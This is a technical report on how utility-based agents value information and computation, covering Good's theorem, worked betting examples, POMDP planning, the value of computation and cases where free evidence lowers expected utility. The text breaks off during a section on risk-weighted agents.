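# Valuing information in agent decision-making, and where utility-based designs fall short

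## How a utility-based agent puts a value on information

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before choosing than if it chooses straight away. The idea is part of decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty. For example, a company might pay for a geological survey before drilling, or a patient might take a blood test before starting a treatment. Designers of artificial agents use the same calculation to decide when a machine should look, test or ask before it acts.

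The standard calculation of information's value applies to a utility-based agent, which has beliefs in the form of probabilities and a utility function that assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Information has no utility of its own, so any value it has must come from the agent's probabilities, its utilities for outcomes, and its rule for choosing acts.

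### Beliefs, acts and outcomes

Most of the literature builds on a framework that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* gives a compact version of it. A state is one complete way the world might be, as far as the agent can tell. An outcome includes everything the agent cares about. An act is a function from states to outcomes, so the agent's act and the actual state together determine what happens. In an example from Pettigrew's *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (2024), a person walking to the shops has two acts (take an umbrella or leave it) and two states that matter (rain or no rain), which gives four outcomes that need utilities.

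If p(s) is the probability of state s, u is the utility function and f is an act, the expected utility of f is

EU(f) = Σ p(s) × u(f(s)), where the sum runs over every state s.

The agent need not store its probabilities and utilities explicitly. As Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Savage's main theorem shows that if an agent's preferences among a rich enough set of acts meet a few coherence conditions, the agent ranks those acts exactly as an expected utility maximizer would, for one particular set of probabilities and one utility function. The zero point and unit of the utility function are arbitrary, much as they are for temperature. A value of information is therefore measured in the units of some utility scale, and a figure like 0.25 means little until one compares it with the stakes or with what the agent would give up for the information, measured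 on the same scale.

Learning changes an agent's probabilities but not its utilities. The agent updates by conditionalization, replacing its old probabilities with those conditional on what it learned, where p(A | E) = p(A and E) / p(E). The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with litmus paper. Suppose a chemist's probability that a liquid is acid, given that the paper turns red, is 9/10. If the paper then turns red, the chemist's probability for acid should become 9/10. The rule applies only if the experience leaves no doubt about E and E is everything the agent learned. If the chemist also smells ammonium hydroxide, which the chemist knows to be alkaline, the red paper is only part of the evidence and 9/10 is the wrong probability.

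In this framework, an observation is a question with a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. Philosophers call such a list a partition. Drawing up the list takes care. Neth imagines a stranger at the racetrack who offers an opinion about which horse will win. The listener learns only that the stranger voiced this opinion. The stranger may be lying or clueless, and the listener's conditional probabilities have to allow for that. A machine that learns about people's wishes from what they tell it has to make the same allowance.

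### Three roles for information

Information can matter to an agent in three ways. It can update the agent's beliefs. It can help the agent make better choices, which makes it worth spending resources to get. The agent may also want the information for its own sake, as people want to know how a story ends, even when no decision depends on it.

Information gain measures how much an observation is expected to change an agent's beliefs, whether or not the change affects any decision. It is measured in bits, and learning the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit. The standard utility-based agent updates its beliefs directly, through conditionalization. It calculates the value of information as a means to an end from its beliefs and a fixed utility function, with no separate component for the task.

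Pettigrew defines the value of information by starting with the value of beliefs. In any given state, a set of beliefs is worth the utility of the act it would lead the agent to pick, and an observation is worth as much as the beliefs that result from it. The value of information is the average worth of the observation across states, weighted by the agent's present probabilities, minus the expected utility of choosing now. Pettigrew regards this definition, more than the theorem they are famous for, as the real contribution of the early papers on the subject.

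This account leaves out the desire to know something for its own sake. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms allows that knowledge may be an end in itself, then turns to its use in decisions. Neth likewise sets aside people who would rather not hear bad news because it hurts. Information wanted for its own sake needs separate treatment, which comes later in this report.

### The weather report and the two horses

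Neth works through the whole calculation in a small example. Horse A and horse B race tomorrow. The agent can bet on either horse, gaining $1 if that horse wins and losing $2 if it does not, or stay out. It counts each dollar as one unit of utility and thinks the horses are equally likely to win, so a bet on either has an expected utility of 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 2 = −0.5. Staying out has a utility of 0, so it is the agent's best option for now.

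Before betting, though, the agent can hear an accurate weather report for free. Rain and sun are equally likely. Horse A has a 3/4 chance of winning in the rain, and horse B has a 3/4 chance in the sun. After a forecast of rain, a bet on A is worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = 0.25, and a bet on B is worth 1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 2 = −1.25. A forecast of sun swaps the two values.

| Act | After a forecast of rain | After a forecast of sun | With no report |
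|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A | 0.25 | −1.25 | −0.5 |
| Bet on B | −1.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best available | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Choosing now is worth 0. Choosing after the report is worth 0.25 whichever way the forecast goes, so the report is worth 0.25, and the agent should pay up to 25 cents for it. A perfectly reliable tip about the winner would let the agent collect $1 every time, so knowing the winner is worth 1. No other information about this race can be worth more than that, so the agent should turn down any tip or stable report priced at $1.10.

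The report's value depends on the bet as well as the forecast. If the loss on a failed bet falls from $2 to $1, the same report is worth 0.5. If the loss rises to $3, the report is worth nothing, because even a 3/4 chance of winning no longer makes betting better than staying out. The weather's effect on the race is the same in all three cases, and so is the information gain about the winner, roughly 0.19 bits.

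Small amounts of information can be worthless for a related reason. With the original $2 loss, a bet beats staying out only if the horse's chance of winning is above 2/3. A vaguer report that raised the favorite's chance of winning from 1/2 to 3/5 would carry about 0.03 bits of information, but the agent still wouldn't bet, so it should pay nothing for the report.

Skyrms shows the value of information on a graph, which is easy to draw for the horse race. The horizontal axis is q, the probability that A wins, and the vertical axis is the expected utility of the best available act. The curve is flat at 0 between q = 1/3 and q = 2/3, then rises in a straight line on each side to 1 at q = 0 and q = 1. The agent starts at q = 1/2, where the curve's height is 0. The report will move this probability to 3/4 or 1/4, with equal chances, and the curve's height is 0.25 at both points. A straight line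 between those two points passes 0.25 above the curve at q = 1/2, and this gap is the value of the report.

Information that is valuable in expectation can still lead to a worse outcome. If an agent hears a forecast of rain and bets on A, but B wins, it is $2 worse off than if it had heard nothing. This kind of loss happens a quarter of the time. Pettigrew makes the same point with an agent that thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 whatever the weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. The agent initially prefers to stay in, since going out has an expected utility of 7. When it learns that it is not raining, it revises that figure to 10 and goes out. If the day is windy, this true evidence leaves it with 6 instead of 8. Asking whether it was raining was still worthwhile, because the agent goes out two times in three, expecting 10,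 and otherwise stays in with 8. The average of about 9.3 is higher than the 8 it gets by not asking.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved, in a three-page note, that the result in these examples is general. Under certain assumptions, free information never lowers the expected utility of a utility-based agent. Let f range over a finite set of acts, let E range over the possible answers to a question, and let EU(f | E) be the expected utility of f after the agent has conditionalized on E. Then

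Σ p(E) × max EU(f | E) ≥ max EU(f),

where the sum runs over the answers and each maximum runs over the acts. The left side is the value of learning first and choosing afterwards. The right side is the value of choosing now. The difference between them is the value of information.

The proof takes a few lines. Let g be an act that is best now.

1. After any answer E the agent can still choose g, so the best act at that point is at least as good: max EU(f | E) ≥ EU(g | E).
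2. Multiply both sides by p(E) and add up over all the answers. The left side of the theorem is therefore at least Σ p(E) × EU(g | E).
3. Averaging the conditional expectations of g over all the answers gives back its plain expectation, EU(g). Since g is best now, that equals max EU(f).

Skyrms points out that the expected utilities of learning first and choosing now differ only in the order of two operations. Learning first means maximizing and then averaging, while choosing now means averaging and then maximizing. The maximum of some averages never exceeds the average of the maxima, so learning first is never worse. It is strictly better unless a single act is best whatever the answer turns out to be. In that case, the observation cannot change what the agent does, so it has no value to the agent.

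Good was addressing a philosophical puzzle that Torsell traces to a 1957 paper by A. J. Ayer, who was criticizing the idea that probability is a logical relation between a statement and a body of evidence. On that view, the probability that a horse will win given its jockey and the probability given its jockey and much other evidence are both correct, which leaves open why anyone should bet on the one that uses more evidence. Good gave the practical answer that doing so has the higher expected utility. He extended this answer to evidence the agent already holds. He treated stored evidence as a record and consulting it as an observation, so the agent should consult the record if doing so takes almost no effort.

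Others had reached the same point earlier. Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, written in the 1920s but not published until 1990, contains a proof. Ramsey's agent adjusts continuous variables instead of choosing from a few options, so the curve has no flat stretch and any observation that shifts the relevant probability at all is worth something. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, about a gambler facing a long series of bets. In Torsell's illustration, the gambler bets on coins from a bag. A gambler who knows only that the coins land heads half the time on average has to make the same bet every time, but one who sees each coin's color first, and knows that red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue ones 30%, can choose a different bet for each color.

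Savage proved a version in 1954. Good cited Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 work on the value of sampling, which gave statisticians a practical method for deciding how much data to collect. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper on "information value theory" helped introduce the idea to engineering.

Good's theorem compares an observation with no observation. Ranking two observations against each other is harder, and Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, worked out when this is possible without knowing the decision. He counts one experiment as more informative than another if, for every decision problem, any expected losses achievable with the second are also achievable with the first. A sufficient condition is that adding random noise to the first experiment can reproduce the second. For example, a weather report is more informative than the same report from a messenger who garbles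 it one time in ten. In the horse race, the garbled report is worth 0.1 and the original 0.25, and the garbled report would not be worth more than the original for any other bet.

Many pairs of observations have no such ranking. A report on the track may be better for some bets, and a report on the jockeys for others. The agent needs the utility function to choose between them, because the choice depends on what is at stake.

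### What the theorem assumes

Skyrms and Neth both take trouble to bring out what the proof relies on. Between them they give roughly this list:

- The agent maximizes expected utility and has a single precise probability for each event.
- The state of the world does not depend on the act, and the act is no evidence about the state.
- The observation is free. It leaves the same acts open with the same utilities, and it does not disturb the thing observed. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello makes sure a match is dry by lighting it.
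- What the agent learns is true, and the possible answers form a partition.
- The agent is certain that it will conditionalize on the answer and then choose the best act by its new beliefs.
- The agent that learns is the same one that chooses.
- The utility function stays the same throughout.

Several of these can fail, and free information can then leave an agent worse off even in expectation, as a later section explains. The fixed utility function raises a different problem. In the horse race, the bet sets the payoffs at 1, −2 and 0, and the only unknown is which horse will win. A machine that acts for a person may not know that person's utility function. The person may have no settled preferences, or the machine may change those preferences while trying to learn them. Sometimes the person wants information for its own sake, or wants to avoid it. Good's formula needs a utility function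 to assign a value to anything. What should an agent do about information in these cases?

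## Calculating what an observation or a computation is worth

Good's formula lets an agent calculate the value of one observation in a few lines of arithmetic. But even with a fixed utility function, calculating the value of a long series of observations can be beyond any computer, and the formula gives no sensible value for the agent's own thinking.

### The steps for one observation

*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) uses an example small enough to work out by hand. An investor can buy a bond worth 1 whatever happens, or a stock worth 3 in one state of the market and −4 in the other. The investor gives the good state a probability of 2/3. Suppose an analyst who is right 80% of the time in either state offers a forecast for a fee of 0.5. The investor can calculate what the forecast is worth as follows.

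1. List the acts and work out the expected utility of each. The bond is worth 1 and the stock 2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 4 = 0.67.
2. Find the best act now. It is the bond, at 1.
3. List the possible answers and their probabilities. The analyst will forecast a good market with probability 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and a bad one with probability 0.4.
4. Update on each answer. A good forecast raises the probability of a good market to 8/9, and a bad forecast lowers it to 1/3.
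5. Find the best act after each answer. After a good forecast it is the stock, now worth 2.22. After a bad one it is still the bond, at 1.
6. Average over the answers: 0.6 × 2.22 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.73.
7. Subtract the value of choosing now, which leaves 0.73 as the value of the forecast, and then the fee. The net gain is 0.23, so the investor should buy.

It is often useful to value perfect information first, because the agent can do so without knowing anything about the source. An investor who knew the true state would buy the stock two times in three and the bond otherwise, for an average return of 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 1 = 7/3. Perfect information is therefore worth 4/3, which is the most the investor should pay for any forecast.

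Statisticians call partial evidence, such as a survey or a drug trial, sample information. A trial with 100 patients has too many possible results to list, so analysts usually estimate its value by simulation. They draw a possible truth from the prior probabilities, simulate a trial, update on the result and record the expected utility of the best act. They repeat this thousands of times and average those utilities.

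### Value is not the same as information gain

Information gain doesn't account for how an observation affects a decision. An unrelated coin toss carries a full bit but is worth 0 to the bettor in the horse race, because no bet depends on it. Counting only bits about the winner would exclude the coin toss, but the number of bits still wouldn't determine the value. The weather report's 0.19 bits are worth 0.25 or nothing, depending on what a failed bet costs.

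Ronald Howard objected in a 1966 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), that information theory ignores what information is worth to a decision maker. In his example, a company is bidding for a contract. Its own cost could be anything from 0 to 1 and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values in each range equally likely. The company's best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost in advance would add 1/96 to that profit, while learning the rival's bid would add 27/96. Yet stating the rival's bid takes only one more bit than stating the cost to the same accuracy. The rival's bid is worth more because a company that knows it can win whenever it wants by bidding just below it, whereas knowing its own cost only lets the company adjust its bid a little, and it may still lose.

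Dennis Lindley proposed information gain in 1956 as a way of choosing experiments. *Active Inference with People* (2026) quotes his remark that the aim of such work "is not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Information gain suits this aim because a scientist publishing data for others may have no specific decision to plug into Good's formula.

Information gain is also the value of information for one special decision, in which the agent's only act is to announce probabilities and its utility is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome. *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) recounts how José Bernardo used this decision in 1979 to fit Lindley's measure inside decision theory. In the horse race, with logarithms to base 2, the agent's expected utility is −1 if it announces even chances now and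 about −0.81 if it waits for the weather report. The difference is the report's 0.19 bits. In *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) extend the point to other measures of uncertainty, showing that anyone who picks one also implicitly picks a set of decision problems. Using bits is therefore not a neutral choice, because it gives the agent the goal of announcing accurate probabilities.

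### Why looking one step ahead fails

An agent choosing among several observations could estimate the value of each one separately, make the best one if its value exceeds the utility lost in making it, and repeat until no observation is worth making. These are one-step estimates because they assume that the agent acts right after the next observation.

Valuing only one observation at a time can fail badly. Suppose an agent has to bet 10 on whether two hidden bits match or differ. Each bit is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, so either bet has an expected utility of 0. Seeing one bit leaves the probability of a match at 1/2, so it is worth 0. Seeing both guarantees a win, so it is worth 10. If each look costs 3, the agent should pay 6 to see both and come out 4 ahead. A one-step agent compares the first look's value of 0 with its cost of 3 and bets without seeing either bit.

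Less contrived problems behave in the same way. In Howard's auction, knowing both the cost and the rival's bid is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, 28/96. *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) gives an example with noisy measurements. One item is worth exactly 1, and another has an uncertain value that averages 0. A single reading of the uncertain item is too noisy to justify its small cost, so a one-step agent chooses the known item, even though several readings in a row would have been worth taking.

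Designers have kept using one-step estimates because looking further ahead takes so much computation. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, note that choosing the next test properly means considering every possible sequence of tests. Twenty available tests can form more than a million different sets, even ignoring their order. Their shortcut uses the statistics of large samples to let an agent estimate the value of a whole set of tests at once.

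If observations have diminishing returns, so that each adds less than the one before, picking the best observation at each step secures at least about 63% of the highest achievable value. Many practical measures have this property, but *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) proved that the value of information does not, even in very simple probability models. An agent may need several pieces of evidence before it has reason to change its action, and until then each piece looks worthless.

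Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that whenever a one-step agent would gather more evidence, an ideal agent would too. A one-step agent may therefore stop too soon, but it never continues when it should have stopped.

### Planning over beliefs

The full remedy is to plan ahead through every observation the agent might make. The usual model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The world has a hidden state, which the agent's acts can change, and after each act the agent gets a noisy observation and perhaps a reward. The agent's belief state is its probability distribution over the hidden state, given everything it has done and seen. This distribution contains all of the past that matters, so the agent can plan as though it were moving from belief to belief:

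V(b) = max over acts a of [ R(b, a) + Σ P(o | b, a) × V(b′) ].

Here V(b) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from belief b, R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward for act a, the sum runs over the possible observations o, and b′ is the updated belief. V(b′) already includes the value of what the agent will learn, so the agent needs no added bonus for curiosity. The essay *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* shows this with a small maze. The agent starts between two possible goals, one with a reward of 1 and the other −10, and can learn which is which only at the far side of the grid. The optimal plan begins with two moves away from both goals, made only to get that information.

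Some designs add an explicit reward for information. In active inference, an approach from neuroscience, an agent scores each plan by adding a term for its practical value and a term for the information it would provide. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) shows that the resulting agent approximates the optimal one. In effect, the information term makes up for the value of information that a cruder planner would miss.

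Nobody can solve the equation above in general. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) describes two obstacles. The first is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With four acts and four observations, there are about a trillion histories after ten steps. The second is that the possible beliefs form a continuous range. A planner can replace that range with a grid, but the number of grid points needed for accuracy grows exponentially with the number of states.

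As far as anyone knows, better programming won't remove these obstacles in the worst case. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that exact planning is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no time limit. Approximate planning is also hard, and some hardness results don't depend on unproved assumptions. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) proves that approximating the long-run average reward is EXPTIME-complete, which rules out any efficient general method, even for a class of problems where the hidden state is occasionally revealed. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) surveys questions about infinite horizons that no algorithm can settle.

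Dobson and colleagues study an easier special case, problems with a fixed number of steps in which one observation always gives the agent at least some minimum chance of guessing the hidden state correctly. If that chance is 0.2, for example, the probability that 21 guesses in a row are wrong is under 1%. The agent doesn't know which guess was right, but it can keep a compact summary of its recent history instead of the whole record, so the planning time grows only a little faster than a polynomial.

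### No single number ranks every source

Giving each source of information a fixed score and always consulting the highest-scoring one can't work, as two bets on a lost parcel show. The parcel is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, two upstairs and two downstairs, and one of the upstairs rooms is a vault. The first bet is on which floor the parcel is on, and the second is on whether it is in the vault. The agent can take either side of each bet, and wins 10 if right or loses 10 if wrong.

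| Source | Information gain about the room | Value for the floor bet | Value for the vault bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of the floor | 1 bit | 10 | 0 |
| Report of whether it is in the vault | 0.81 bits | 5 | 5 |

The report of the floor is worth nothing for the vault bet, because whatever the agent hears, it can do no better than bet against the vault. Any fixed score, in bits or otherwise, would rank one report above the other for both bets, and so be wrong about one of them.

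Blackwell's ordering avoids this by leaving some pairs of sources unranked. A noisy version of a source is never more useful than the original. Blackwell proved the converse for finite sets of states in 1953. If one source is at least as useful as another for every decision, then the second is equivalent to a noisy version of the first. Neither parcel report is a noisy version of the other, so each is more useful than the other for some decision.

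Changing the value of one option can change which of the others an agent should look at first. In an example from Hay and colleagues, an agent picks one of three options. Option 1 is worth 1.5 or −1.5, option 2 is worth 1.75 or 0.25, each with equal chances, and option 3 has a known value. Before picking, the agent can look at option 1 or option 2 to learn its value, and each look subtracts 0.2 from the agent's payoff. If option 3 is worth 0, the agent should start with option 1. If option 3 is worth 1, it should start with option 2, because a bad result there would now make it choose option 3.

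Blackwell's guarantee also depends on the agent choosing the best act after every answer. Iqbal and Rainforth studied data that someone else will act on by a fixed rule, and found that better data can then do harm. In the horse race with a $2 loss, a bettor might follow a rule of betting on any horse whose chance of winning is above 0.6. With no report, the bettor would not bet. A vague report that raised the favorite's chance to 0.65 would trigger a bet with an expected loss of 5 cents. A designer who fixes part of an agent's decision procedure therefore has to recheck the value of every input to it.

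Two decision problems can also be compared, just as two information sources can. De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, shows that one problem makes every possible piece of information at least as valuable as a second problem does if and only if the first is equivalent to the second plus a separate, independent decision, with the two payoffs added together. Doubling all the stakes meets this condition, since it amounts to facing the same decision twice.

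The proof uses the kind of curve that Skyrms drew for the expected utility of the best act. The value of information depends on how this curve bends. All information is worth at least as much in problem M as in problem L exactly when the gap between their curves, M minus L, is convex, meaning it never bends downward. Any such gap is the curve of some decision problem, and that is the problem one has to add to L.

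Most changes to a decision fail this test. Adding an option can make information worthless, as it would if someone offered the horse-race bettor a sure $1 for staying out. Cutting the loss on a failed bet from $2 to $1 doubled the value of the weather report, but it does not make all information more valuable. Suppose horse A has a 1/4 chance of winning, and a tip will reveal either that A is certain to lose or that the race is even. With a $2 loss, the tip is worth 0.25. With a $1 loss, it is worth 0, because betting on B is already the best act and neither tip makes another act better.

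### What thinking is worth

An agent can also improve a decision by thinking, such as by searching further ahead in a chess game or checking a long sum. The standard formula gives all such work a value of 0. The laws of probability require every logical truth to have a probability of 1, so an agent that obeys them is already certain whether any given number is prime. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. Updating on something that already has a probability of 1 changes nothing, so no computation could lead the agent to a different act.

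*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) illustrates the problem with a locked safe. The safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning that number is worth $1,000,000. The combination has 40 binary digits. The standard calculation values the first 20 digits at $0, because they do not change the probability of any secret number. But anyone who wanted the secret would pay for them, since they cut the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million.

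The digits have a sensible value once the agent's work is limited. Halpern and Pass allow it about a million tries (2^20). Without the digits, it has a 1 in 2^20 chance of opening the safe, which is worth about 95 cents. With them, it is sure to succeed, so the digits are worth almost the full $1,000,000.

In Halpern and Pass's general framework, the agent chooses an algorithm instead of an act, and its utility depends on both the result and the resources used to run the algorithm. The agent may be unsure how long an algorithm will take or whether its answer will be right. To represent this uncertainty, the framework includes what philosophers call impossible worlds, such as a state in which a composite number is prime. The value of information is then calculated as usual, with the best algorithm in place of the best act.

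In another of their examples, an agent wins $1,000 for correctly stating whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for passing. If the agent thinks primes and non-primes are equally likely and can't test the number, it should pass, and a fast, reliable test would be worth $999 to it. If the number is instead drawn at random from those below 2^40, about 3.7% of which are prime, the agent can always answer "not prime" and expect to win about $925 on average, so the same test is worth only about $75.

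With this solution, the agent's beliefs about mathematics no longer obey the usual laws of logic. The framework also doesn't explain where these beliefs should come from, so a designer still has to supply a reasonable estimate of how often a particular algorithm is right.

### Choosing which computations to run

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a more practical approach around 1990, building on earlier proposals by James Matheson and I. J. Good. They treated each computation as an act whose result the agent does not yet know. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of a computation's value as the expected improvement in the agent's decision from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the computing. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

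Hay and colleagues turned this into a precise decision problem. The agent has several options of uncertain worth and can run simulations, each of which gives evidence about an option and subtracts c from the agent's payoff. At every point it either runs another simulation or stops and takes the option with the highest estimated value. Suppose one option is known to be worth 0.5, and another succeeds at an unknown rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. One simulated success would raise the estimate for the uncertain option from 1/2 to 2/3, while a failure would lower it to 1/3, and the agent would take the known option instead. Before subtracting c, the first simulation is worth 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 − 1/2, or about 0.083.

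They also proved that the expected number of computations an ideal agent runs is never more than the value of perfect information divided by c. In the example with one known option, an ideal agent never runs more than 22 simulations when c is 0.01 per simulation.

A fixed limit like this does not always exist. Suppose the uncertain option succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, with equal chances. The agent's beliefs then depend only on the number of simulated successes minus the number of failures. Whenever the two are equal, the agent has the same beliefs it started with, so if simulating was worthwhile at the start, it is worthwhile again. An ideal agent will stop with probability 1, but if it is unlucky, it can put more computation into a decision than the decision was worth.

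Game-playing programs had often chosen which moves to simulate using methods designed for slot machines, where each trial costs money. Hay and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because simulating a terrible move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Slot-machine methods avoid options that look bad, even when a closer look might change the decision, and they have no rule for when to stop.

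Their alternative, a "blinkered" policy, works out the best plan of simulations for each option on the assumption that the agent will study only that option. This looks further ahead than a one-step estimate and still takes little computation. In tests with 25 options, the blinkered policy outperformed every other policy, while the one-step policy soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. A related method, which estimates an upper limit on the value of further simulations, won up to 64% of its games of Go on a small board against a standard program. But the blinkered policy works only if each computation gives information about a single option. The bet on two matching bits doesn't meet this condition, because each bit affects both sides of the bet.

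### How long to spend deciding

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation, so a thorough agent would ask whether that was worth doing, then whether asking was worth it, and so on without end. Good coined the term "Type II rationality" for choosing one's computations optimally before acting, but an agent that tried to do this might never make the original decision.

One reply to the regress is to stop at the first level and use a rule that takes little computation. A one-step or blinkered estimate is good enough if it takes much less time than the computations it helps to choose among, as when each simulation takes an hour. Halpern and Pass can also count the difficulty of finding an algorithm against it. But they don't count the computation their agent needs to compare the algorithms on its list and pick the best, so the regress remains, one level up.

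Other replies leave the work to the designer. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) traces several of them. Under the standard of bounded optimality, which Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed in 1995, the best program is the one that does best in its environment on the machine that has to run it. That program need not reason about its own reasoning. Anytime algorithms always have some answer ready and improve it as they run, so a designer can measure in advance how fast the answers improve and set a stopping time. A designer can also train a rule beforehand for choosing computations, as in *Learning to select computations*, so the agent only has to apply it.

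These replies stop the regress, but none makes the agent ideal by its own standards. The designer sets the rule for how much thought the agent gives to each kind of problem, and that rule may be wrong if the agent meets a different kind.

Language models that reason at length before answering face this choice constantly, and ordinary training has not taught them to make it well. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with each question's points marked and one reasoning budget for the whole exam. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given (a correlation of 0.68 between a question's position and when they tackled it). The effort they spent on a question was at most weakly correlated with its points (0 to 0.11). Telling the models to plan made them spread their effort more evenly, but they still did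 not favor the questions worth more. The seven were Qwen and DeepSeek models, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems of late 2026.

A separate controller that explicitly decides what an agent should work on next seems to help. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), an agent with this step did better than direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across four benchmarks and three frontier models. It also used more of its budget, so some of the improvement may have come from doing more work rather than choosing it better.

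## Checking whether free information can make the agent worse off

Under the assumptions of Good's theorem, a utility-based agent has no reason to skip a free observation. But real agents break most of these assumptions, and when one fails, an agent that gathers all free information can expect to do worse than one that chooses immediately.

In the cases that follow, the agent can work out in advance that looking at the information will leave it worse off on average. This is a different problem from bad luck, such as backing the losing horse after an accurate forecast.

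### An agent that may misread the evidence

Good's proof assumes that the agent is certain it will conditionalize. Neth points out that this assumption is about the agent's beliefs and can fail even if the agent never makes a mistake. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that has always updated correctly but thinks it might update incorrectly next time.

In the horse race, suppose the bettor has a probability r of taking a forecast of rain for one of sun, or the reverse, without noticing. It then backs the wrong horse. By its present probabilities, a bet after a correct reading is worth 0.25 and a bet after a misreading is worth −1.25. Hearing the report is therefore worth

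0.25 × (1 − r) − 1.25 × r = 0.25 − 1.5r.

If r is 0.1, the report is still worth 0.1. If r is greater than 1/6, the report's value is negative, and the bettor should refuse to hear it even though it is accurate and free.

Errors in a report do less damage than the agent's own errors in reading it if the agent allows only for the first kind. If a messenger garbles the report one time in five and the bettor knows it, the bettor will give the favorite only a 65% chance of winning, which is too low to justify a bet, so it loses nothing. If the bettor instead misreads the report one time in five without allowing for it, it bets with full confidence and loses 0.05 on average. A designer who knows the error rate could fix this by making the agent allow for its own errors when it chooses.

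In Neth's examples, Ann bets on the second of two coin tosses and can watch the first. In one version, the coin has an unknown bias, so the first toss is informative. After seeing heads, she should give heads a 2/3 chance on the second toss and make a small bet (win 1 or lose 1), which is worth 1/3. But she might overreact, become more than 90% sure of heads, and make a reckless bet (win 2 or lose 10), which is worth −2 by her present probabilities. Without watching, she can do no better than 0. Watching makes her worse off if the chance of overreaction exceeds 1/7.

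Neth also proves that if an agent gives any positive probability to departing from conditionalization, free information has negative value for some decision. For example, suppose that after some answer the agent should think an event 50% likely but might think it 60% likely. It is then offered a bet that wins 9 if the event happens and loses 11 otherwise. The bet is worth −1 at 50% but appears to be worth 1 at 60%, so the agent takes it only if it has made the mistake.

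The proof assumes that the agent's errors are unrelated to which act is actually best. Under the same assumption, doubts about updating can never raise the value of information. Without this assumption, an agent could depart from conditionalization and do better, as a clairvoyant would.

None of this means imperfect agents should avoid information in general. Neth replaces Good's formula with one that uses the agent's present conditional probabilities to value the act the agent will actually choose after each answer. The result can be positive or negative, depending on the decision, and 0.25 − 1.5r is one example.

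Neth gives two main reasons why an agent should have such doubts. First, whether it will conditionalize is an empirical question, and any physical agent, including an AI system, can malfunction. Second, if an agent assigns probability 0 to its own errors, no later evidence of error can change its mind. People already act on such doubts. Teachers grade papers without seeing the names because they might give too much weight to a student's earlier A, and some investors avoid checking their portfolios every day in case they overreact to small movements.

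A designer can look for this failure by giving the agent many observations for which the correct update is known and recording which act it picks after each. Errors that don't change the act do no harm. If the errors are independent, a second reading helps. When r is 0.2, a bettor that bets only when two separate readings agree has an expected gain of 0.25 × 0.64 − 1.25 × 0.04 = 0.11, instead of an expected loss of 0.05.

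### Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes

Good's theorem applies only to agents that maximize expected utility. Some philosophers and economists think a rational agent may be more cautious, and the philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory of how such an agent evaluates acts. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) explain the calculation in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*. The agent starts with the utility of an act's worst outcome. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. If the weight equals the probability, the total is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might use the square of the probability, so a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%.

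The example uses two lotteries based on a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. The agent holds one of 100 equally likely tickets and counts each dollar as one unit of utility.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risky | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

The safe lottery is worth 1,000. The risky one has a worst outcome of 0, a 99% chance of at least 1,000, and a 10% chance of another 1,000. Weighting each gain by its squared probability makes the risky lottery worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = 990.1, so the agent prefers the safe one.

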